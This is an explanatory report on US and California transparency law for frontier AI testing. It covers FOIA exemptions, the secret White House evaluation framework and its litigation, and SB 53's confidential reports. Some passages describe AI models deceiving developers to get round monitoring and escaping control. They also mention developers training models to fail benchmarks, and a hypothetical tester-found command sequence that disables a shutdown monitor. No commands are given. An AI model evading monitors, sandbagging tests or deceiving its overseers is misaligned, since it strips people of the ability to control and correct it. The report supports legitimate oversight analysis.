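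The Act can also conceal what officials do. In April 2026, in a case brought by the law firm Husch Blackwell, a federal judge let the Commerce Department withhold the government's own final proposals to add foreign companies to its export-restrictions list. The judge also considered that, since 2016, agencies have not had to separate out the releasable parts of a record that Exemption 3 covers, although the department had done so (FOIA Advisor).

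That reasoning could affect AI because the Commerce Department has already used export-control powers on AI models. Protect Democracy told the court that in June 2026 the department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive, which led to the worldwide suspension of two models. Nobody had applied for a licence, so the secrecy provision covers the directive less clearly than it would cover an application. The department could still argue that the directive is related information.

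### Classified material and internal advice

When an agency relies on Exemption 1, judges usually defer to its prediction of harm to national security if the prediction is specific and plausible. In the Husch Blackwell case, the Commerce Department satisfied the judge by explaining that release could reveal intelligence targets and enforcement priorities. To withhold an AI evaluation, an agency would need to give a similar explanation, for instance that the results show which of the agency's defences a model can penetrate.

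Exemption 5 includes a privilege for deliberations, which protects opinions and recommendations made before a decision so that staff can disagree candidly. The privilege doesn't normally cover purely factual findings or the final decision, and a recommendation can lose it if an official formally adopts the recommendation. The exemption covers only communications within or between agencies. A developer's letter arguing for a lenient assessment would usually fall outside it, because the developer is pursuing its own interests.

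Courts sometimes interpret this limit loosely. In *Georgia v. Department of Justice* (2025), the D.C. Circuit applied Exemption 5 to legal work that government lawyers had exchanged with private parties in related lawsuits against Georgia (Heise and Huff). If a federal agency and an AI developer defended a testing programme together in court, they might claim the same protection for their lawyers' exchanges, though not for routine correspondence about test results.

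### What binds officials

Exemptions under the Freedom of Information Act permit an agency to withhold records, but the Trade Secrets Act makes some disclosures a crime. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets or certain other confidential business information without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and must be removed from the job. The D.C. Circuit has held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4. An agency therefore usually cannot choose to release a developer's secrets, although it can choose to publish its own deliberations, which Exemption 5 allows it to withhold.

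Under Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan issued in 1987, an agency must normally warn a company before releasing its information to someone who requests it. The company can object, and if the agency disagrees, it must explain why in writing and give the company time to go to court. In the 737 MAX case, FAA specialists reviewed each of Boeing's objections and accepted most. Boeing withdrew the rest, and the FAA released the material they covered.

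If the agency rejects a company's objections, the company can sue to stop the release, in a "reverse-FOIA" suit. The leading case is *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), in which Chrysler tried to block disclosure of reports on its employment of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions don't forbid disclosure, and that a company can't sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act. But it can ask a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, and argue that disclosure would violate the Trade Secrets Act. The requester has no equivalent warning period, and learns of the company's objections only if the agency mentions them or the case reaches court.

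These safeguards apply to formal disclosures. They can't recover a document that an official has already leaked.

### When a broken promise takes property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by the amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research on its pesticides so it could sell them, and Congress later allowed the EPA to disclose some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

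Whether Monsanto could claim compensation depended on when it had submitted the data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the pesticide law expressly guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, so breaking it could be a taking. Before October 1972, the law contained no such guarantee, and the Trade Secrets Act didn't amount to one. After September 1978, Monsanto knew the new rules and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell its products. Even for data covered by the guarantee, Monsanto could only seek compensation and could not prevent the disclosure.

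Congress could therefore promise secrecy to AI developers today and later change the rules for future submissions without paying them. If it also made earlier submissions public, it might owe compensation for any trade secrets in them. A developer whose failed safety test becomes public has a weaker claim under the case, because the failure may not be a trade secret.

The AI company xAI tried to extend this argument to information it had never given an agency. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including where the data came from, how much there is and how the developer cleaned it. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) calls those three facts trade secrets and describes how xAI protects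 them, such as through confidentiality terms for employees and time-limited access to datasets. xAI argued that forced publication takes the whole property, because a trade secret's value lies in keeping others out.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI hadn't identified its own precisely enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that the judge criticized xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals". He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would succeed in its claim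 that the law violates its freedom of speech, but that wasn't enough for an injunction.

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse the ruling, and the court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports the law in a brief described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argues that judges should review rules requiring accurate information about commercial products less strictly. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, according to the Institute for Law & AI, which makes it harder to argue that compliance necessarily destroys a developer's secrets.

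*Monsanto* helps xAI less than the company suggests, because California never promised to keep this information confidential. xAI also knew about the disclosure rule before releasing models such as Grok-3 and Grok-4, which came out after the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024. Its position is stronger on Grok-1 and Grok-2, which came out before the signing but are still covered because the law applies to models released since 2022.

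### Why an agency cannot contract out of FOIA

The public has a right to request records, and an agency and a company can't waive that right by contract. If a promise of secrecy were enough to exempt a record, an agency could hide anything that a company also wanted to hide. The D.C. Circuit gave essentially this reason in *Washington Post Co. v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1982), when it refused to treat a promise of confidentiality as sufficient on its own.

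Since *Argus Leader*, a government promise of confidentiality has mattered more under Exemption 4, but it still can't make noncommercial information commercial or make an official's own conclusion count as information obtained from the company.

Boilerplate notices also have limited value. A congressional committee put a notice on its emails to federal agencies saying they were "not 'agency records'" under FOIA. In 2025 a judge held that the emails were agency records anyway, partly because the committee had attached the same notice to every message without considering its contents (Heise and Huff). A developer that stamps the same notice on every page of its submission can expect similar scepticism. Specific limits on how an agency may use and keep a document are more likely to deny the agency control of it.

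The developer's claim for compensation is also weak if FOIA requires an agency to release a document it promised to protect, because FOIA was already law when the developer signed the agreement. A promise is safer when Congress writes it into a statute, as it did with the promise that covered Monsanto from 1972 to 1978.

### An evaluation report, passage by passage

Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model from Larkfield, the invented developer, under nondisclosure terms, and writes a 20-page report. One passage explains how Larkfield's monitoring system decides when to shut the model down. Another gives a sequence of commands that disables the monitor. CAISI's testers discovered the sequence themselves, and Larkfield hasn't yet fixed the flaw. The last passage concludes that the safeguard is inadequate for public release. A reporter requests the whole report.

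The design detail is the easiest to withhold. CAISI wrote the passage, but the information came from Larkfield, so the 737 MAX ruling allows the agency to treat it as "obtained from a person". Larkfield can show that it keeps the design private and received a written assurance. It can also explain how a competitor would copy the monitor and why other developers would share less if the design were disclosed. If Larkfield had already described the design in a conference talk, Exemption 4 would no longer cover it.

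The unpatched flaw is harder to keep secret, even though publishing it could do the most damage. The testers found it themselves, so Exemption 4 applies only if describing the commands would reveal Larkfield's confidential design. The 2015 information-sharing law protects only what companies share with the government, so it doesn't cover what federal testers discover. FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information. Agencies once used Exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules, to withhold some sensitive material, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps of explosives stores.

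CAISI has two other options. It could have the commands classified if their release would damage national security, for instance because federal agencies use the same monitor. It could also rely on the Federal Technology Transfer Act if the tests took place under a cooperative research agreement covered by the Act. The Act lets an agency protect research results for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the company. The Justice Department lists this provision among those that courts accept.

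The agency's conclusion has the weakest protection. The word "inadequate" doesn't describe how the monitor works, and Larkfield didn't supply it. Exemption 5 could cover the passage if a tester wrote it as advice to a director who had not yet decided what to do, and if CAISI explained how release would harm its deliberations. The exemption probably wouldn't apply if the director adopted the passage as CAISI's official finding. Larkfield may lose customers when the finding comes out, but Exemption 5 isn't meant to prevent damage to companies.

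| Passage | Exemption 4 | Other possible grounds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the monitor | Applies if Larkfield keeps it private and release would cause harm | Exemption 3, under a research agreement | Withheld |
| Commands that disable it | Applies only if they reveal the design | Exemption 1 if classified; Exemption 3, under a research agreement | Probably withheld, but vulnerable in court |
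| "Inadequate for public release" | Does not apply | Exemption 5 if advice before a decision; Exemption 1 if classified | Released if it is an official finding |

CAISI must then separate what it can release from what it can withhold. The reporter might receive a page that reads "Testers disabled the monitor by [redacted]. The safeguard is inadequate for public release." But in the 737 MAX case, the FAA persuaded the court that even tables of contents would reveal Boeing's methods. Courts presume that an agency has separated the material properly unless the requester offers some evidence that it hasn't, which is hard for a reporter to find without seeing the redacted text.

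Before sending the page, the Commerce Department would notify Larkfield, which could object to all three passages. If the department rejected its objection to the conclusion, Larkfield could bring a reverse-FOIA suit. Larkfield would probably lose, because the Trade Secrets Act protects Larkfield's secrets but doesn't cover CAISI's opinion of them. Still, the suit could delay publication until after the model's launch.

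## What secrecy terms come with federal testing of frontier models, and what have outsiders learned?

Federal testing of frontier models began in 2024, under agreements that a small Commerce Department unit negotiated with individual companies. The public knows about these agreements mainly from press releases. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a more secretive system involving the White House, the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA). Outsiders have had to rely on the order itself, leaks to reporters and a FOIA lawsuit to learn about that system.

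### CAISI's agreements with developers

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute, working closely with its British counterpart, planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

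The announcement summarizes the memoranda without reproducing them and doesn't mention confidentiality, so readers can't tell what the institute could publish, whether a company could edit a report first, or how long testers had to keep a company's secrets. The Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026 that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. If so, the institute published its findings by choice, and officials could later stop publication without breaking an agreement.

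On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. It doesn't include the agreements either, or explain which earlier terms changed.

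Some of the practices it describes make secrecy more important to developers. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what the models could do without them. A thief would find such a version more useful than the public one. Evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, so a company's material can reach officials well beyond CAISI. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. If the government classifies what testers learn there, anyone requesting those records would have to overcome both Exemption 1 (classified information) and Exemption 4 (companies' confidential information).

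By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers had not released.

### What Executive Order 14409 promises

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains a public promise of confidentiality. Section 3(b)(ii), printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a framework through which developers can give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to "other trusted partners". These partners are organisations that receive a model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order makes the government's access conditional on "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection", along with rules on how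 the government may use and disclose what it receives.

The promise covers more than keeping documents from journalists. Insider-risk rules would deal with government staff who might steal or leak a model, and limits on use could stop an agency from using a model it received for testing for anything else. But the word "appropriate" leaves the terms to the framework, so nobody can judge the promise without reading the framework.

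Developers can't enforce the promise through the order itself, because under Section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer whose model leaked would need to rely on a signed agreement or on trade secret law. The Congressional Research Service also warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, and a promise of nondisclosure does little to reduce that risk.

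The order classifies the benchmarking process, which the government uses to assess models' hacking abilities and decide which models are covered. It doesn't classify the framework. This distinction makes sense because developers who knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them and escape review, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worried American officials. Publishing the procedure for submitting a model, or the limits on what officials may do with it, wouldn't reveal the tasks.

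### The halt to CAISI's public reports

A week after President Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's account, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

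CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies, so the instruction mainly reduced what the public could learn. Concern about misuse is a good reason to remove dangerous details from a report, but a weaker reason to withhold every report, because readers can learn that a model is unusually good at hacking without learning how to make it hack.

The instruction may also have reflected a struggle over who controls AI testing. Some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

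Accounts differ on how long CAISI was meant to stop publishing. Gizmodo describes a pause during implementation, while the letter from Senator Budd's office refers to reports that officials had directed CAISI to "cease" publication. A pause could have ended in August, when the White House completed the framework.

### A framework for invited companies

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework had been "complete by the deadline", but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*), "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them ..."

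The next day, officials went through the framework with company staff. Forlini (2026), reporting for Fortune, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies involved, and sources told Axios that Nvidia staff took part. The White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

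Reporters soon learned some of the framework's contents from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source system with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, and explicitly avoids restricting them after release.

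The same sources said that during the 30-day review, the framework would limit employees' access to the model, require storage in a high-security environment and call for detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions. If companies do so, the review may miss risks from internal use, since a developer's engineers may have been working with the model for months by then.

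Outsiders have learned from these leaks roughly which models the framework covers and how the government would guard them. The leaks don't cover how officials choose trusted partners, whether foreign governments can qualify, or what happens if reviewers conclude that a model is dangerous.

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported two defences of the secrecy: national security and the document's evolving nature. It also reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models, which supports the second defence. But an official had just described the framework as complete, and agencies often publish policies they expect to revise.

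Critics accepted part of the national security argument. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works."

Secrecy could also discourage companies from taking part. People in the industry told Semafor that firms outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. The government was concealing its own terms, whereas the usual argument for confidentiality is that developers share more if the government protects their information. Officials had told companies that the government would hold a public event promoting the framework later in August.

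In an August letter, senators urged the administration to work with Congress on a public framework grounded in statute (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked for an unclassified explanation of current policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and its signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They also warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source labs. The next day, CBS News' *White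 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not released it.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy had already requested the framework under FOIA, sending nearly identical requests on 7 August to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) sought the framework's text, the names of companies participating in it or considered for it, and its legal basis, along with equivalent records about GOLD EAGLE, the federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

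Protect Democracy asked for expedited processing, which FOIA offers when an organisation that mainly distributes information shows an urgent need to inform the public about government activity. An agency has ten days to decide whether to expedite. ONCD answered on the tenth day that it would need "more than 20 days due to limited resources". Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal and appealed. Commerce and the Treasury missed the deadline. OSTP asked the group to deliver its request by other means, and the group did so on 25 August.

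On 1 September the group sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) sought "the unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", including the criteria for granting access to models, and stressed that the group was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The complaint contrasted the government's silence with the response to the Hugging Face attack, after which OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed reports within about six weeks. Researchers working on the failures in those reports couldn't find out whether the federal review tested for them.

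The group also asked the court for an immediate order requiring the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September, then release the records or justify withholding them by 30 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) acknowledged that such orders are uncommon in FOIA cases, but said courts had granted them when records would otherwise arrive too late for a public decision, such as a census or an impeachment trial. The group argued that information about the framework could become outdated within weeks, because the government might apply the rules to several new models before an ordinary lawsuit ended. Its supporting declarations included one from California state senator Josh Becker.

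OSTP soon produced 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. The scientist and AI commentator Gary Marcus, who received copies from Protect Democracy, found little in them except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US Chief Technology Officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories, according to Bot Mutiny:

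- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

The narrower request no longer asked which developers had joined the framework, although letters about trusted partners might reveal some of them.

### The October index

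ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October. It withheld all 30 records (60 pages) it had found in the narrowed categories and said it could not reasonably separate any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, based on a copy of the letter, also reported that ONCD declined to produce key documents despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny gives the fullest account of the letter and its Vaughn index of the withheld records.

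| Withheld record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authorities | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, all emails except one Commerce letter | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

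The government used Exemption 4 only for the messages about trusted partners, which it said drew on confidential customer lists that ONCD had received. So it did not cite protecting companies' trade secrets as a reason for withholding the rules.

Outsiders still learned from the index that officials were clearing organisations for early access before the framework was complete, because the earliest message about trusted partners predates the framework by five weeks. The timing fits what was already public. After its June directive to Anthropic, the Commerce Department first restored access to the Mythos 5 model for selected partners only, then lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI agreed in late June to limit its new models to partners that the government had vetted.

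The index lists no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. The agencies may have no such document, or their searches may have missed it. Protect Democracy could challenge the searches but would need evidence that they were inadequate.

As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

### Is the framework properly classified?

The letter claims that unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The government can argue that even a description of the framework might expose the classified benchmarking. For example, the text might state which results trigger a review, or how officials protect a model that could break into foreign networks. If the government made its argument in that much detail, a judge would probably defer to it.

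Protect Democracy can point out that the executive order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. It can also cite the official's remark about "unclassified" things and the government's decision to go through the document with companies. If any of the company staff lacked security clearances, officials would have to explain why it was proper to show them a document too sensitive for the public.

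None of this settles the question, because the official spoke anonymously and didn't expressly call the whole framework unclassified. Courts generally treat a secret as public only after a specific, official public disclosure, so neither the official's remark nor leaks to Axios would be enough on their own.

The government may also have classified the framework after August. Executive Order 13526, which sets the general rules on classification, allows an agency to classify a document after someone requests it, but only if the agency considers each document individually and a senior official takes part in or directs the decision. A judge could ask when the government classified the framework, who made the decision and which passages would cause harm if released. The judge could also read the seven-page document in private.

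Even if some passages are properly classified, the agency must separate them from the rest. Withholding a threshold based on the secret benchmark would be easier to defend than withholding a rule about which office receives a company's application. It is therefore harder to justify withholding the whole framework than withholding parts of it.

### Does the cybersecurity law cover it?

For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects the cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with federal agencies. The framework appears to be neither, because the government wrote it to explain how developers can submit models for review.

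The government's best argument is that the framework's security arrangements count as defensive measures, which the Act defines to include procedures that protect an information system. The framework reportedly requires secure storage and access logs. But the government wrote these procedures for companies, so they aren't information that companies shared with the government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, so the framework could contain some of their suggestions. That would justify withholding particular passages at most.

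The Act is also a poor fit for the names of trusted partners, because a list of customers doesn't describe a vulnerability or a way of stopping an attack. The government could argue that the names were part of a larger exchange of threat information, but it would still have to show that they met the Act's definitions.

Protect Democracy also argues in its complaint that the Act can protect companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE but does not give the government legal authority to create the clearinghouse.

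### Is it advice or a final policy?

The letter cites three privileges under Exemption 5. The deliberative process privilege protects advice given before a decision, the attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice, and the presidential communications privilege protects communications with the President and close White House advisers.

The deliberative process privilege fits the draft executive order well. The draft is dated nine days before the President signed the final version and, according to the index, includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, about authorities. The attorney-client privilege may protect that discussion too. But the draft is the only record the government identified on the legal basis for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If a court upholds the exemption, the public will be left with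 the final order, which cites only the President's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States".

The completed framework is much harder to describe as advice, because the White House announced that it had met its deadline and then presented the document to companies. Officials could have adopted it as current policy even if they intended to revise it later. Showing it to companies with their own commercial interests also weakens the claim that it was part of internal deliberations.

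The government has a stronger argument under the presidential communications privilege, because it can cover final documents as well as drafts. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own FOIA request for the framework, told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the implementing agencies "do not have executive privilege". The privilege belongs to the President, but agencies can invoke it for communications with the White House. Executive Order 14409 provides for consulting the White House Chief of Staff through the National Cyber Director.

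Agencies have used Exemption 5 for other work that a president ordered. An earlier executive order required each agency to send the President's domestic policy adviser a plan for promoting voter registration (D.C. Circuit, 2025). When a conservative legal group requested the plans, the Treasury and two other departments withheld theirs in full, according to *America First Legal Foundation v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023). Those plans were reports to a presidential adviser, whereas the AI framework was meant to guide people outside the government, since it sets out a procedure for companies to follow.

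Protect Democracy can also argue that the framework is secret law. The government can reply that the framework is voluntary and that, under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing. But the June directive to Anthropic showed that officials could stop the release of a model by other means. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the system to Semafor as a "de facto licensing regime". If companies expect punishment for staying out, the framework affects them much as a binding rule would. This would be easier to prove with the framework's text and a list of participants, neither of which the government has disclosed.

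### Can customer lists hide the government's choices?

The government's case for Exemption 4 is strongest for the names of trusted partners, because a developer's customer list is commercial information that companies often keep private. The government wrote the messages, but under the 737 MAX ruling it can still withhold the parts that reveal what developers submitted.

National security may also justify withholding some names. An organisation with early access to a powerful hacking model could become a target for spies who want to steal the model. It might also be using the model to find weaknesses in a power grid or a bank, and an attacker who knew its name could work out where to look.

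But trusted partners are the government's choices as well as a company's customers. Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that companies shut out of early access can't find out why, and that the public can't check whether officials favour particular businesses or countries. A developer may have a commercial reason to hide its customers from rivals but none to hide how officials chose between them.

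Suppose that ONCD emails Larkfield, the invented developer from the earlier examples, to approve early access to its new model for a hospital group and two banks. The email names the three organisations, gives a start date and explains that ONCD selected them because they run essential services. Larkfield has never disclosed these customers. ONCD could probably withhold the names, but it could release the rest:

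> ONCD has approved early access for [redacted], [redacted] and [redacted] from 14 September. We selected these organisations because they operate essential services.

A reader would learn how many partners ONCD approved, when, and on what grounds, but not who Larkfield's customers are. If one of the banks had announced that it was using the model, ONCD would also struggle to justify withholding that bank's name.

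The real messages average less than two pages each. Some may contain little except names, while others may give reasons or set conditions. The government would need to explain why it couldn't separate and release any part of any of the 28 messages, including the opening lines and signatures.

### Who will see the auditors' reports?

Private auditors may soon examine developers as well. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September.

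Hiring an auditor doesn't by itself give the public or the government a right to read the audit. FOIA doesn't cover a report that stays with the company, even if officials read it there. If the company gives an agency a copy in confidence, people can request it, but Exemption 4 may allow the agency to withhold much of it.

The contract between the company and the auditor could matter more than FOIA. Anthropic and OpenAI had already sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. If the auditors' contracts give companies similar control, the public may learn only that an audit took place, unless the company agrees to release a version of the findings.

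## What does California's SB 53 keep out of public records, and who still sees it?

The rules in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, are public, unlike those of the White House framework, but the law keeps secret some of the information that developers send the state. It exempts three kinds of record from the California Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, reports on assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports from certain employees. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

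The law applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

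### The three exempt records

**Critical safety incident reports** come from any frontier developer, which must file with Cal OES within 15 days of discovering the incident. The report itself is short, as the Larkfield example showed. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
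- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception by a model is the only type of incident that can qualify as reportable before anyone is harmed. The public can also report incidents, and the public-records exemption appears to cover those reports as well as developers' reports.

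If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The exemption covers only reports submitted to Cal OES, so a police department would need another ground for withholding the warning.

Only large frontier developers must file **internal-use reports**, which summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They send these summaries to Cal OES every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The law doesn't list what a summary must contain, and it gives Cal OES no express right to the full assessment. Even within the agency, Cal OES must restrict the reports to staff with "a specific need to know".

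These summaries may contain the earliest warnings the state receives. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, pointed out that the most serious risks may emerge well before a developer releases a model.

**Covered employee reports** come from staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 protects these employees from retaliation if they reasonably believe they are revealing a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The reports have no deadline or set form.

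SB 53's public-records exemption matters mainly for reports to the Attorney General, because a complaint to a manager stays inside the company and a complaint to a federal agency falls under FOIA. An engineer outside the safety team is not a covered employee, so SB 53 doesn't exempt that engineer's report, though California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer. The Attorney General would have to rely on other rules to withhold the report, such as the confidentiality of the state's whistleblower hotline.

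The three exemptions have no expiration date and no public-interest test. Each covers the whole report, so Cal OES can refuse to release even the date of an incident.

SB 53's exemptions don't cover records of how Cal OES oversees developers. If someone requested its instructions for reviewing reports, its staffing plans or its contracts with outside experts, the agency would need one of the ordinary public-records exemptions to refuse.

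### What the public can still read

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework explains how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, tests for them, reduces the risks, protects model weights, responds to incidents and manages risks from internal use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

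The results of following a framework's procedures go into a transparency report, which a developer must publish no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

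SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A model that only the company's engineers use needs no report, however long they use it. The public can read how the company says it manages internal use, but only Cal OES receives summaries of its assessments of the risks from that use.

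Developers can black out passages in these published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the full text for five years.

This rule lets readers see that something is missing, but not check whether the reason is good. A person who thinks Cal OES has wrongly withheld a record can sue under the Public Records Act. The public can't sue over a developer's redactions, because only the Attorney General can enforce these parts of SB 53. The law doesn't expressly entitle the Attorney General to see the full text, so getting it could require an investigation or a lawsuit. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large frontier developers.

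The redaction rule covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with SB 53. When Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier examples, voluntarily published an account of its incident with four pages blacked out, the law didn't require it to explain the redactions or keep an unredacted copy.

### Passing reports to legislators

Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports and covered employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When they do, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They can still send a report that contains a trade secret, because the law only requires them to weigh these risks. But it doesn't require them to weigh a legislator's need for the information or to explain a decision to withhold a report.

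SB 53's provision for passing on reports doesn't mention internal-use summaries. Together with the need-to-know rule, this omission gives Cal OES good grounds for refusing to share the summaries with a legislator. A legislative committee could try to subpoena them, since SB 53 doesn't limit the Legislature's general power to demand documents, but the committee would first need to know there was something worth demanding.

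SB 53 also sets no confidentiality rules for legislators who receive a report, so an official worried about leaks might withhold a report that could have been shared safely with a few members under agreed conditions.

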